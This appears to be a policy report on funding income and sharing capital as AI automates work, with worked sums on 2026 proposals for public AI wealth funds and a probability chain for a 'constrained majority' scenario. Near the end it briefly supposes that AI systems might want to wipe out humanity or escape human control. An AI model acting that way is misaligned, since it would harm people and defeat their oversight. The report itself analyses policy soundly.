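A UBI adds the same amount to every income, so it changes the dollar gaps between people only if they pay different amounts toward it. In an example economy, ten households have a total income of 100. They split 25 in wages equally, and one household also receives all 75 in capital income. The government pays each household 2, which costs 20. The table ignores any change in how much people work or save.

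| Source of the 20 | Owner's income | Each other household's income |
|---|---|---|
| No payment and no tax | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| Tax on wages | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| Tax on consumption, if the owner saves half | 66.8 | 3.7 |
| Tax on consumption, if everyone spends everything | 64 | 4 |
| Tax on capital income | 59.5 | 4.5 |

With a wage tax, the government takes 2 from every household and gives the same 2 back. With a tax on capital income, the other nine households are 80% better off.

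Wages also become a poor source of revenue as labour's share of output falls. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) derives the most a government can raise by taxing them, given that people work less as tax rates rise. If people work 0.5% more for each 1% rise in take-home pay, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but 22% when it is 25%. Raising that 22% would require a tax rate of 89%.

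While AI replaces only some workers, taxes on the others can help support them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate AI's Impact on Inequality* (2026) models two groups, one whose pay AI raises and one whose pay it lowers. Because total output grows, a tax on the first group can fund a payment that leaves both better off than before. Full automation would leave no well-paid group of workers to tax.

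The payment also has to grow with the economy, and its size will depend on what it is indexed to. Suppose the government pays out 10% of all capital income. That is 4% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 7.5% when the labour share is 25%. A payment set at a fixed share of output would stay at 4%. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for an index that grows more slowly than their own income, so voters might have to defend the formula for decades.

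### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes as the main source of revenue when work brings in little but people still consume most of what the economy makes. A tax on consumption at a constant rate reaches all spending, whether the money comes from wages, investment returns or existing wealth. It doesn't penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every tax that Americans pay today.

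Very rich people save a lot, and in the table a consumption tax does less for the other households when the owner saves half. The government collects the rest of the tax only when the owner or an heir spends the savings, and people who already have everything they want may never spend them. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if a few owners reinvest nearly all their returns, governments have to tax the capital directly. In a constrained-majority world, this could become necessary early.

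### Taxes on tokens, chips and robots

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A token tax is a tax on this use of AI. Since very few people own AI software, such a tax might at first reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital. Growiec and colleagues expect this effect to fade as software's share of income falls. A 50% tax on software earnings raises 5% of national income if software earns 10% of that income, but only 0.5% if software earns 1%.

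Falling prices show how this could happen. According to Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), the price of a million tokens at the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 in about three years. A 10% tax would have raised $2 at the old price and $0.04 at the new one. People would have to use fifty times as many tokens for the tax to raise the same revenue. Usage may well grow enough to offset falling prices for some years, so a token tax could be useful during that time.

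Hardware stays scarce under full automation, so taxes on chips and robots should not fade in the same way. But they raise the cost of everything made with machines. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use computing. He also doubts that legislators could define taxable computing without either leaving easy loopholes or taxing every device with a processor. He notes that spending on computing is still small compared with the American economy, so funding a UBI would take enormous tax rates. This last objection would weaken if chips and robots came to earn most of the country's income.

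Permits are another way to charge for hardware. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan in which countries cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and divide the revenue equally. In their model, this works like a capital tax that funds a UBI. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies have to pay before they build.

### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone an equal holding of income-earning assets. Of the instruments that Growiec and colleagues compare, only UBC makes ownership itself more equal. Under partial automation, it evens out income from capital, but wages still differ. Under full automation, nearly all income comes from capital, so if a fund held a fifth of all capital in equal portions, each person's portion would earn nearly a fifth of the average income. Parliament would not have to approve the payments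 each year.

The holding can grow with the economy because the underlying companies grow in value, but the fund keeps its share of all capital only if it reinvests as large a part of its income as other owners do. If the economy grew by 18% a year and the fund paid out everything it earned, its share would fall from 20% to less than 1% in 20 years. To keep its 20% share, the fund would have to reinvest much of its income, so people would receive less than the size of their holding suggests.

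Growiec and colleagues also think that people must not be able to sell their holdings or buy other people's. If 2% of the remaining holders sold their holdings each year, 45% of people would own nothing after 30 years. A ban would have to cover loans against future payments, which amount to a sale. The fund would also have to take back each holding at death and issue new ones at birth. Otherwise an only child would inherit two holdings from their parents, and a child with three siblings would inherit half of one.

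A government can buy the shares for such a fund at the market price. Korinek and Lockwood see buying early as insurance, because the shares would gain most in futures where tax revenue from wages collapses. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have jobs.

A government can also make companies hand over shares. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal by Garman in which large firms transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales inside the country, so that it would gain little by moving its headquarters abroad. But repeated transfers work much like a tax on capital. If a company has to issue 1% more shares every year and give them away, its owners lose about 1% of their stake each time. A single unexpected transfer would discourage investment less, if owners believed it would never happen again.

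### The case for taxing wealth everywhere

Trammell and Patel want a globally coordinated tax on capital, with high rates that rise with wealth. They accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would be more efficient, but it would still let ownership of capital become more concentrated, and they expect power to become concentrated with it. They argue that if the only aim were to equalise what people can spend, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

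They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People tend to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they expected to live long enough to use. A tax on large bequests should therefore discourage less saving than a tax people pay while alive. The government could use some of the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a grant at birth. But an inheritance tax does little if owners live very long or keep their fortunes in trusts that the tax doesn't cover.

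Trammell and Patel also suggest rules on how fast people spend their wealth. The rich would have to spend at a minimum rate, as American foundations already must, so that the fortunes of those who save the most don't outgrow everyone else's. There would also be a maximum rate for people with little capital, to stop them from using up the only source of income they and their children will have.

Taxing capital slows growth, especially in an automated economy, where growth comes from adding machines. Korinek and Lockwood calculate how heavily a government should tax capital whose owners reinvest nearly everything. In their simplest version, the best annual tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly estimate at about 4%. If extra income matters less to people as they get richer, the government should tax capital more heavily while people are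 still poor. The best rate is then about 11% for capital that would grow by 20% a year without the tax.

A 4% tax cuts annual growth from 20% to about 15%, which leaves the economy 56% smaller after 20 years than it would be without the tax. An 11% tax cuts growth to about 7%. The higher tax funds payments more than two and a half times as large at first, but after about 14 years the lower tax funds larger ones. A government therefore has to choose between favoring people who lose their wages early and favoring people who will live on the payments later.

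### Capital that moves abroad

A country that raises its tax on capital when others don't may drive capital away. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who puts all new money into one after the other raises its tax. If capital earns 5% and nothing wears out, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If capital earns 20%, this takes just over two years. Wear and obsolescence speed up the shift because owners can replace old equipment in the low-tax country. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, so a stock of chips loses about half its value in two years.

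Automation also makes it easier for capital to leave countries that tax it heavily. A factory that needs skilled engineers has to be near them, while one run by robots can go wherever energy is available and taxes are low, perhaps even to international waters or space. Trammell and Patel do not estimate how much capital would move, and shortages of power stations or permits could slow it down. Their reasoning still implies that a single country would find it harder than it is today to sustain a high tax on capital.

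Countries could solve this by coordinating, but coordination might also become harder. Today's tax havens have small economies that large countries can threaten. In 2010 the United States passed a law that put a 30% tax on American payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. A haven with robot factories could become too powerful to threaten in this way. If a country started with a tenth of the world's capital and its capital grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world's grew by 15%, it would hold half the world's capital in about 18 years.

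Trammell and Patel hope AI will help governments monitor each other and make believable promises. An agreement also has better prospects if only a few countries have the chips, energy and factories that fast growth needs. These countries would have to agree before one gained a large lead, because the leader would then have little reason to sign.

### When workers pay a tax on machines

Albrecht argues that a capital tax can hurt workers even if every country charges the same rate, because people can avoid it by saving less. If savers want a 3% return after tax and the government takes 40% of capital income, new machines have to earn 5% before tax, or nobody will pay for them. With fewer machines, each costs more to use. Firms in competitive markets have no spare profit to cover the extra cost, so wages fall.

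The loss grows as machines do more of the work. If using machines becomes 1% more expensive, wages fall by about 0.5% when capital's share of income is one third, but by about 3% when it is three quarters. Albrecht adds that a tax shrinks the stock of machines more when machines and workers can easily replace each other. Robots that build robots would make the problem worse, because owners could quickly expand or shrink the stock as returns change. Trammell and Patel rely on the same features when they predict extreme inequality.

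Paying out the revenue doesn't fully compensate workers in this model. When capital receives three quarters of income, a small tax that makes machines 1% more expensive raises about 0.75% of output, and total wages fall by the same amount. Workers would have to receive all the revenue to break even, and a larger tax would leave them worse off even if they did. People without jobs would gain from the payments, but largely at the expense of people who still had jobs.

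This argument applies to the long run, in an economy where people still earn wages. Owners can't take back money they have already put into machines, so they bear much of a new tax in its first years. Under full automation, people earn hardly any wages, and the tax's main drawback is slower growth. Albrecht's objection therefore matters most during partial automation, which may last several decades. For that period he prefers a broad consumption tax. He would also end the tax system's bias against labour, under which a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines.

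### Land and monopoly profits

Economists use the term rent for income that is not a reward for saving or building. Land, for example, would exist even if its owner received nothing, and a monopolist can earn more than it needed to justify its investment. In principle, a government can tax rent heavily without slowing growth. Korinek and Lockwood would also count income from radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps datasets that nobody can copy as rent.

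A tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn. If an acre brings in $100 a year and the tax is $110, nobody will want to own it. Resources earn only about 5% of income, so a tax that took all of those earnings would raise no more than the 5% payment calculated earlier, or $45,000 per American after tenfold growth.

This revenue rises when land and energy become more expensive. The household in the earlier calculation spends a fifth of its money on resources. If resource owners' share of income stays at 5%, its $45,000 buys what $16,000 buys today. If their share doubles, the tax can fund $90,000 a head, which buys what about $19,000 buys today. If their share falls to 1%, the tax funds only $9,000 a head. A resource tax gives some protection against expensive land, but it can't guarantee a comfortable life.

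Including urban land would raise the limit above 5%. But much of that land is valuable because it is close to other people and businesses, and its value could fall if automated firms could operate anywhere. Tax officials would also have to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

Competition can shrink monopoly profits before anyone taxes them. In an article quoted by Marginal Revolution, the economist Jason Furman argues that customers can switch between AI systems so easily that companies have to pass their gains on to users. The standard subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while the models have improved greatly. This competition would give most people cheap AI but wouldn't make them owners of chips, land or power stations, so it complements shared ownership but can't replace it.

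### Steering technology towards workers

Governments could also try to keep human work valuable by influencing which technologies companies develop. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that companies invest too little in AI that extends people's judgement or helps them learn. They blame poor incentives, the influence of past choices and an ideology that favours automation. Their remedies include investment in health care and education, changes to the tax code and legal protection for workers' expertise.

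It is hard to tell in advance which technologies will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change and regard only one, the creation of new tasks, as clearly good for them. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's job may raise the novice's pay and lower the expert's. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that their paper left him unsure what pro-worker AI is. An official awarding subsidies would face the same problem, since a system that helps nurses today may replace them after a few upgrades.

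Unlike payments, steering keeps people in work that somebody needs, so they can still strike and keep some power as well as an income. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering is worth more when the safety net is less efficient, for example where governments are bad at delivering benefits. In their model, the benefits of steering rise as technology devalues labour, but only up to a certain point, after which they fall and redistribution becomes the better policy.

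The warehouse robot from the section on wages shows why. Suppose the government taxes robots to protect a job that pays $40,000 a year. When a robot costs $15,000 a year, keeping the person in the job costs $25,000 more than using the robot. If the robot did the work and the worker received that $25,000 instead, the worker would be $15,000 a year poorer. When the robot costs $3,000 a year, the worker could receive $37,000 without working, at no extra cost to anyone. That is only $3,000 less than the job pays for a full year's work.

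Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour essential forever, because the profit from replacing people grows as long as wages do. That is a good argument against steering technology as a permanent solution, but delaying that replacement by ten or twenty years would still be valuable. *Steering Technological Progress* recommends using the time to build the systems that people will need later. The danger is that governments will protect jobs and put off creating the taxes or funds that would replace wages.

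### The instruments side by side

Power in this table means a say in what owners and governments do.

| Instrument | What it changes | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Income | Any stage, if owners pay for most of it | Workers fund it themselves, or it grows too slowly |
| Consumption tax | Income | While owners spend much of what they receive | Owners reinvest nearly everything |
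| Token tax | Income | Early, while AI software earns large profits | Software's share of income shrinks |
| Tax on chips and robots | Income | Mainly under full automation | It discourages investment, or companies build elsewhere |
| Progressive tax on wealth | Income and ownership, with some power | Mainly under full automation, with international agreement | Capital moves abroad, growth slows and wages may fall |
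| Inheritance tax | Ownership across generations | When fortunes pass to heirs | Owners live very long or use exempt trusts |
| UBC | Ownership and income, and power if the shares carry votes | Any stage, but most under full automation | People sell their holdings, or the fund reinvests too little |
| Tax on natural resources | Income | Any stage, up to the resource share of income | Resources earn too little to support everyone |
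| Competition | Prices and monopoly profits | While customers can switch easily | Scarce hardware and land stay in few hands |
| Steering technology | Wages and workers' power | Partial automation | Machines become too cheap for people to compete with |

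## Do the sums on the funds proposed in 2026

In 2026 politicians and companies proposed several plans to give the public a share in AI companies. To allow comparison, the payments below are calculated as if each fund paid out 5% of its value a year, split equally among about 342 million Americans.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would have to give half of its equity to a public fund by issuing new shares. The bill counts data centres, chips and advanced robots as AI, as well as models. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so each existing share would represent half as much of the company.

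*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases the $7 trillion on current valuations. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or $1,023 a person.

It is unclear where the $350 billion would come from. The fund could not sell its shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends but admits that many AI firms make no profit. To raise $350 billion, companies would have to pay all shareholders, including the fund, annual dividends of 5% of their market value. For Anthropic, at its November offer price, that is $75 billion. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives its third-quarter revenue as $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the dividend would exceed its revenue.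 Dividends of 1% would give each American about $205.

The tax would also be less of a one-time event than its supporters suggest, because it would apply to every new company that crossed $200 million in AI sales. A firm whose sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would lose half its equity. Investors would expect this and pay less for shares in young companies.

BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump could veto a new version.

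### Five percent stakes

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supports public equity in AI companies but not a 50% stake, as Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. Altman suggests that each leading American developer give a 5% stake instead. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value such stakes in six companies at about $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each American $117 a year.

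Hill and Menke describe Altman's fund as a trust that would eventually run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the rest grew by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is $410 a year for each American, after which the payments would stop. Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа* instead compares the plan to Alaska's permanent fund, so it seems undecided whether the fund would be spent down or kept permanently. In July, RTTNews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) described the idea as at an early stage and likely to need approval from Congress.

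Hill and Menke would rather have the government borrow $200 billion a month for ten years and buy index funds. They expect the shares to be worth $45 trillion at the end, leaving $21 trillion after the government repays the $24 trillion it borrowed, but they don't subtract the interest. At the rates they use, 10% on shares and 4.5% on bonds, the shares would be worth about $40 trillion and the debt with interest would be about $30 trillion. The remaining $10 trillion would pay each American roughly $1,460 a year. That is more than Sanders's fund would pay, and the plan takes nothing from existing owners. But if the shares earned less than the interest on the bonds, taxpayers would owe the difference.

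### A token tax that buys shares

The hedge fund Bridgewater proposes a 35% tax on AI use. The government would use the proceeds to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them directly to citizens. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports an estimate that the tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. If that is the total over the whole period, it would buy each American about $1,750 of shares, which would pay $88 a year. If the tax raised that much every year, each person would receive another $1,750 of shares each time, and the holdings could become substantial within a decade.

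Bridgewater also proposes using some of the revenue to cut taxes on workers and support people who lose their jobs, which would leave less to buy shares. Its executives have discussed the proposals informally with politicians from both parties. Critics doubt that officials could measure AI use well enough to tax it, and ask whether a government that has to buy AI shares would be subsidising the industry.

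### Anthropic's public benefit fund

On 18 October Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good. At the offer price those shares are worth $75 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American $11.

The fund could grow, because the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. If each step is 50% above the last and the company's value grows tenfold to $15 trillion, the board could add shares five times. The fund could then hold 15% of the company and pay each American about $330 a year. But the board doesn't have to add the extra shares, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that even the first 5% needed stockholders'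 approval.

Cash payments are only one possible use of the money. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, Anthropic has mentioned donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations", without saying who might qualify. About 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, counting this fund, the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' donations. Even if all those shares went into one fund for Americans, it would pay each of them $44 a year.

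### Trump Accounts

Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children under 18, are the only programme of this kind already operating. About 70 million accounts exist. The government pays $1,000 into the account of a child born between 2025 and 2028, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026) points out that an adult has to request the payment, even if the Treasury opened the account automatically.

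The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) announces a total that comes to about $130 per account. The total includes promised gifts, and the programme has not published how much of the money has arrived.

In November, SpaceX and Elon Musk promised every U.S. child two SpaceX shares, one from the company and one from Musk. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* puts the whole gift, including shares from another executive, at about $18 billion. BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million* values the two shares at $255 and says that the company's share is due in December and Musk's after June 2027, subject to approvals. A 5% payout on $255 would be about $13 a year. According to Quinn's *Musk Doubles SpaceX Share Offer to US Kids*, families can sell the shares after five years or at the end of the year in which the child turns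 17, whichever comes first.

The accounts may widen gaps between children, because families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year. At a return of 7%, the government's $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by age 18. A child whose parents also add the maximum every year would have about $173,000, roughly 50 times as much.

### Malaysia and Britain

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, agrees in principle with Sanders's idea and has told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund. His government has not said how it would pay for the fund or who would benefit. Malaysia has no company like OpenAI or Nvidia whose shares it could take, but it does host foreign data centres and can set conditions on them. Google, for example, is to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply as part of a $15 billion investment. The water spending is a one-off sum equal to about 17 ringgit per Malaysian.

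The British MP Liam Byrne would use similar leverage. His *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, data or infrastructure helps private firms. Access to electricity gives the government good leverage, since some companies have been told to wait until 2033 for a grid connection. The proposal is not government policy and has no agreed size. If the fund owned £100 billion of assets, a 5% payout would give each person in Britain about £72 a year.

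### Fifty years of Alaska's fund

Altman's colleagues and Sanders both cite Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The state's constitution has required since 1976 that at least a quarter of its mineral royalties go into a permanent fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings, but they cannot spend the principal without changing the constitution.

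For more than three decades, the dividend followed a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Then oil prices fell, leaving the state with a budget deficit. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend has to compete with other spending for an annual appropriation. Since 2018 a separate law has let the state draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators decide how much of that goes to residents and how much to public services.

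The payments have varied a lot since then. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since.

The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 people. Paying out 5% of the fund would give each person about $6,000, six times the actual 2025 dividend. The rest of that money pays for services that Alaskans would otherwise have to fund through taxes. Sanders's fund would start with only about $20,500 per person.

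His bill would leave the payments just as exposed to politics, because Congress would have to appropriate the money each year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cash. The $1,023 is therefore the most that people would receive at a 5% payout, and a Congress with a large deficit might give them much less. Alaska's record suggests that the shares are safer than the payments, at least if a constitution protects them. An act of Congress would not protect them nearly as well, because a later Congress could repeal it.

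### How much company values would have to grow

The American poverty guideline for one person, $15,960 a year, is a low standard for a decent minimum income. A fund that pays out 5% a year would need $319,200 of shares per person to pay that much, or about $109 trillion for the whole country. Sanders's fund would start with $7 trillion, so the companies' values would have to rise 15.6-fold after inflation. The guideline for a family of four is lower per person, at $8,250.

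| Fund | Starting value | Yearly payment per American | Growth needed, one person | Growth needed, family of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,023 | 16 times | 8 times |
| Altman's 5% stakes | $800 billion | $117 | 136 times | 71 times |
| Bridgewater's tax, as a running total | $600 billion | $88 | 182 times | 94 times |
| Anthropic's fund, first 5% only | $75 billion | $11 | 1,460 times | 750 times |

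A child with the government's $1,000 and both SpaceX shares would need the holding to grow about 250-fold.

Share prices would take about 41 years to grow 15.6-fold if they rose by 7% a year after inflation, and about 17 years if they rose by 18%. The companies would then have to pay out about $11 trillion a year, half of it to private owners. The $11 trillion is over a third of what the United States produces in a year today, but only 3.5% of what an economy ten times larger would produce. Sanders's fund could therefore support a basic floor if AI transforms the economy and the companies in the fund keep a good share of the gains.

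If the economy grew tenfold and company values grew only at the same rate, Sanders's fund would pay $10,230 per person. That would put a family of four comfortably above the poverty guideline but leave a single adult well below it, not counting any rise in land and energy prices. Altman's fund would pay $1,170 per person. It could support people by itself only if AI companies grew far faster than the rest of the economy, and competition between them makes that less likely.

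### Volatile prices

A payment tied to one industry can fall just when people need it. SpaceX's value fell from $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading in June to about $1.95 trillion in November. Under Sanders's bill, the payout follows the fund's average value over one year, so if AI shares halved and stayed low, the payment would soon halve too.

Sanders replies that the public cannot lose money on shares it never bought. That is true of the government's accounts, but a household that relied on the payment would still have to cut its spending if it fell. Basing payments on a five-year average, as Alaska does, would give the household more time to adjust. Hill and Menke respond by proposing that the fund own the whole stock market, which would also keep it valuable if the gains from AI went to companies outside the AI industry.

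Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises the possibility that diluting pension savers' shares would take money from the people the bill is supposed to help. For most Americans, the gain would be much larger than the loss. If households own AI shares in the same pattern as other public shares, the poorer half would bear about 1% of households' losses and receive half of the payments. The concern is stronger for teachers or police officers whose pension funds hold a lot of technology stock, because a fall in share prices could leave those funds short of what they owe.

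### A state that profits from the firms it regulates

If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, Sanders's fund would pay each American about $100 less a year. If the companies had already grown tenfold, the same percentage cut would reduce the yearly payment by about $1,000. Voters who live on the payment might then oppose rules they would otherwise support.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot be neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also taxes, investigates and buys from them. He adds that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with income from resources they already owned (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Sanders answers that AI is also built on a public resource, the accumulated knowledge and work of humanity.

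The conflict of interest already exists on a smaller scale. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the federal government has put about $10 billion into these stakes, and that Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, a possible next target for government investment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a public fund could help protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A company that fears strict laws could therefore benefit from giving up 5% of its shares.

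Sanders's bill is meant to limit this danger. Seven commissioners would run the fund, at most four of them from one party. They would have to publish their votes and could not own AI shares or use the fund to bail out a failing company. The directors they appointed could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. The bill also bans coordinating rival companies, but American Action Forum doubts that this ban would work when the same commission, with the same goals, had directors at all of them.

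These safeguards reduce the pressure to weaken regulation, but they make the payment less certain. A commission that blocks a profitable product to protect jobs gives up some of the money meant to support people without jobs. The bill leaves open how much income the public should sacrifice for control.

### Benefits that stop at the border

Sanders's argument about humanity's knowledge does not justify paying only people in the United States. Divided among everyone on Earth, his $350 billion would come to about $43 each. Supporters can reply that other governments could set up their own funds, as Malaysia is considering. But a country without large AI companies has to buy shares or bargain for them, and the poorest countries have little money and few data centres to bargain with. Musk's shares go only to American children, and Anthropic has not said in which countries people might receive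 its money.

### Stakes without votes

Sanders wants the public to be able to stop developments that would harm it. His fund would receive the same mix of share classes that existing owners hold, so it would get half the votes at each company and half of the special shares that control Anthropic. It could then block a decision but not pass one alone.

A 5% stake gives far less power. In a company with Anthropic's structure, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the votes. The SpaceX gift is about 1% of the company, spread across 70 million accounts. Anthropic's fund would give the public no votes, because the company would own it outright.

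Some supporters see weak public control as an advantage. Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, Greg Jensen, argues that giving shares to citizens would leave politicians less say over when and how people are paid. Hill and Menke prefer index funds partly to keep the government out of individual companies. Both arguments are reasonable if the aim is a secure income, but they don't address concerns about the owners' power.

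### Which proposals would change who owns AI

Only Sanders's bill would change ownership on a large scale at once. It would transfer half the industry to a public fund and give the fund real power over the companies, even if the first payments were small or late. It also has the least support among those companies. Hill and Menke's fund would give the public a large stake in the whole stock market, but with less control and a lot of borrowed money at risk.

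The effect of Bridgewater's plan depends on how long the tax lasts. If it raised $600 billion in total, that would buy about 4% of six of the largest companies, which Hill and Menke's estimate implies are worth $16 trillion together. If it raised that much every year, citizens could come to own a large part of the industry, provided they kept the shares.

Altman's stakes and Anthropic's fund would hand out small sums and would not change who has control. At their present size, Trump Accounts would do the same, although they put shares in people's own names. Munis reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to fund the accounts with government stakes in AI companies. If the $800 billion from Altman's plan went into the 70 million accounts, each child would have about $11,400 of shares, but their parents, who are more likely to lose their wages in the next twenty years, would have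 none.

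## Put a probability on the scenario

The constrained-majority scenario requires several things to happen, and any of them might not. A forecaster can list them in order, estimate how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. The result still rests on guesses, but two people who disagree about the overall probability can compare their estimates for each step and see where they differ.

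### Five conditions

With invented figures, purely for illustration, the chain looks like this:

1. AI can do all or nearly all work by 2050: 0.5
2. People keep control of AI: 0.8
3. A small group owns most of the capital: 0.6
4. Everyone else has a decent floor: 0.6
5. The arrangement lasts at least a generation: 0.5

The product, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, is 0.072, or about 7%.

Each figure assumes that the conditions above it hold. The figure for the floor is therefore the probability of a decent floor in a world where few people earn wages and a small group owns most of the capital. That could be much lower than the probability across all possible futures, which someone might put at 80% because most people still have jobs in many of them.

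A deadline of 2100 would raise the first figure, and requiring the arrangement to last for centuries would lower the last one. The chain also leaves out worlds where a constrained majority exists before full automation, as could happen in Korinek and Suh's model when workers have different skills. Counting those worlds would raise the total.

### Which disagreements matter most

Halving any one of the five figures halves the result, so the disagreements that matter most are those where people's estimates differ by the largest factor. The next table changes one figure at a time. The ranges are rough guesses at how far apart estimates in this debate are, since few people have published a number for any individual condition.

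| Condition changed | Range | Probability of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automation by 2050 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.7% to 13% |
| People keep control | 0.5 to 0.95 | 4.5% to 8.6% |
| Concentrated ownership | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.6% to 11% |
| Decent floor | 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.4% to 11% |
| Lasts a generation | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.4% to 13% |

The scenario's probability depends most on automation and duration. Settling the question of ownership, which gets much of the attention in this debate, would change the probability by a factor of three at most.

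Control matters least, because the estimates are closer together. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems able to wipe out humanity will want to do so, which fits the 0.8 in the chain. He would raise this to 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary business incentives pushed them. (People could also lose control without dying out, so 0.8 may be generous.)

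The probability of the scenario is about 1 in 6,700 if all five figures are at the bottom of their ranges, and 62% if all five are at the top. The figures have to average about 0.87 for the probability to reach 50%, so anyone who thinks the scenario is more likely than not has to be confident about nearly all of them.

### With and without redistribution

Redistribution affects the last three conditions, and its effect depends on whether the government hands out cash or capital. The next table keeps the 40% chance that automation arrives and people stay in control, and divides it among four outcomes. The last three probabilities in the chain, again illustrative, are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 with little redistribution; 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 with large cash payments; and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 if the government spreads ownership of capital.

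| Outcome | Little redistribution | Large payments | Shared ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained majority for a generation or more | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| Constrained majority that ends sooner | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Concentrated ownership without a decent floor | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| Widely held capital | 8% | 8% | 32% |

Large payments more than triple the probability of the scenario, because they keep people out of destitution without changing who owns the capital. The scenario is about as unlikely with little redistribution as it is with shared ownership. The most likely alternative is destitution if there is little redistribution, and a society where most people own a real share if ownership is shared. A low probability is therefore good only if the most likely alternative is better than the scenario.

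### What economists expect

The most detailed evidence on automation and wealth comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave underrepresented groups more weight in the results.

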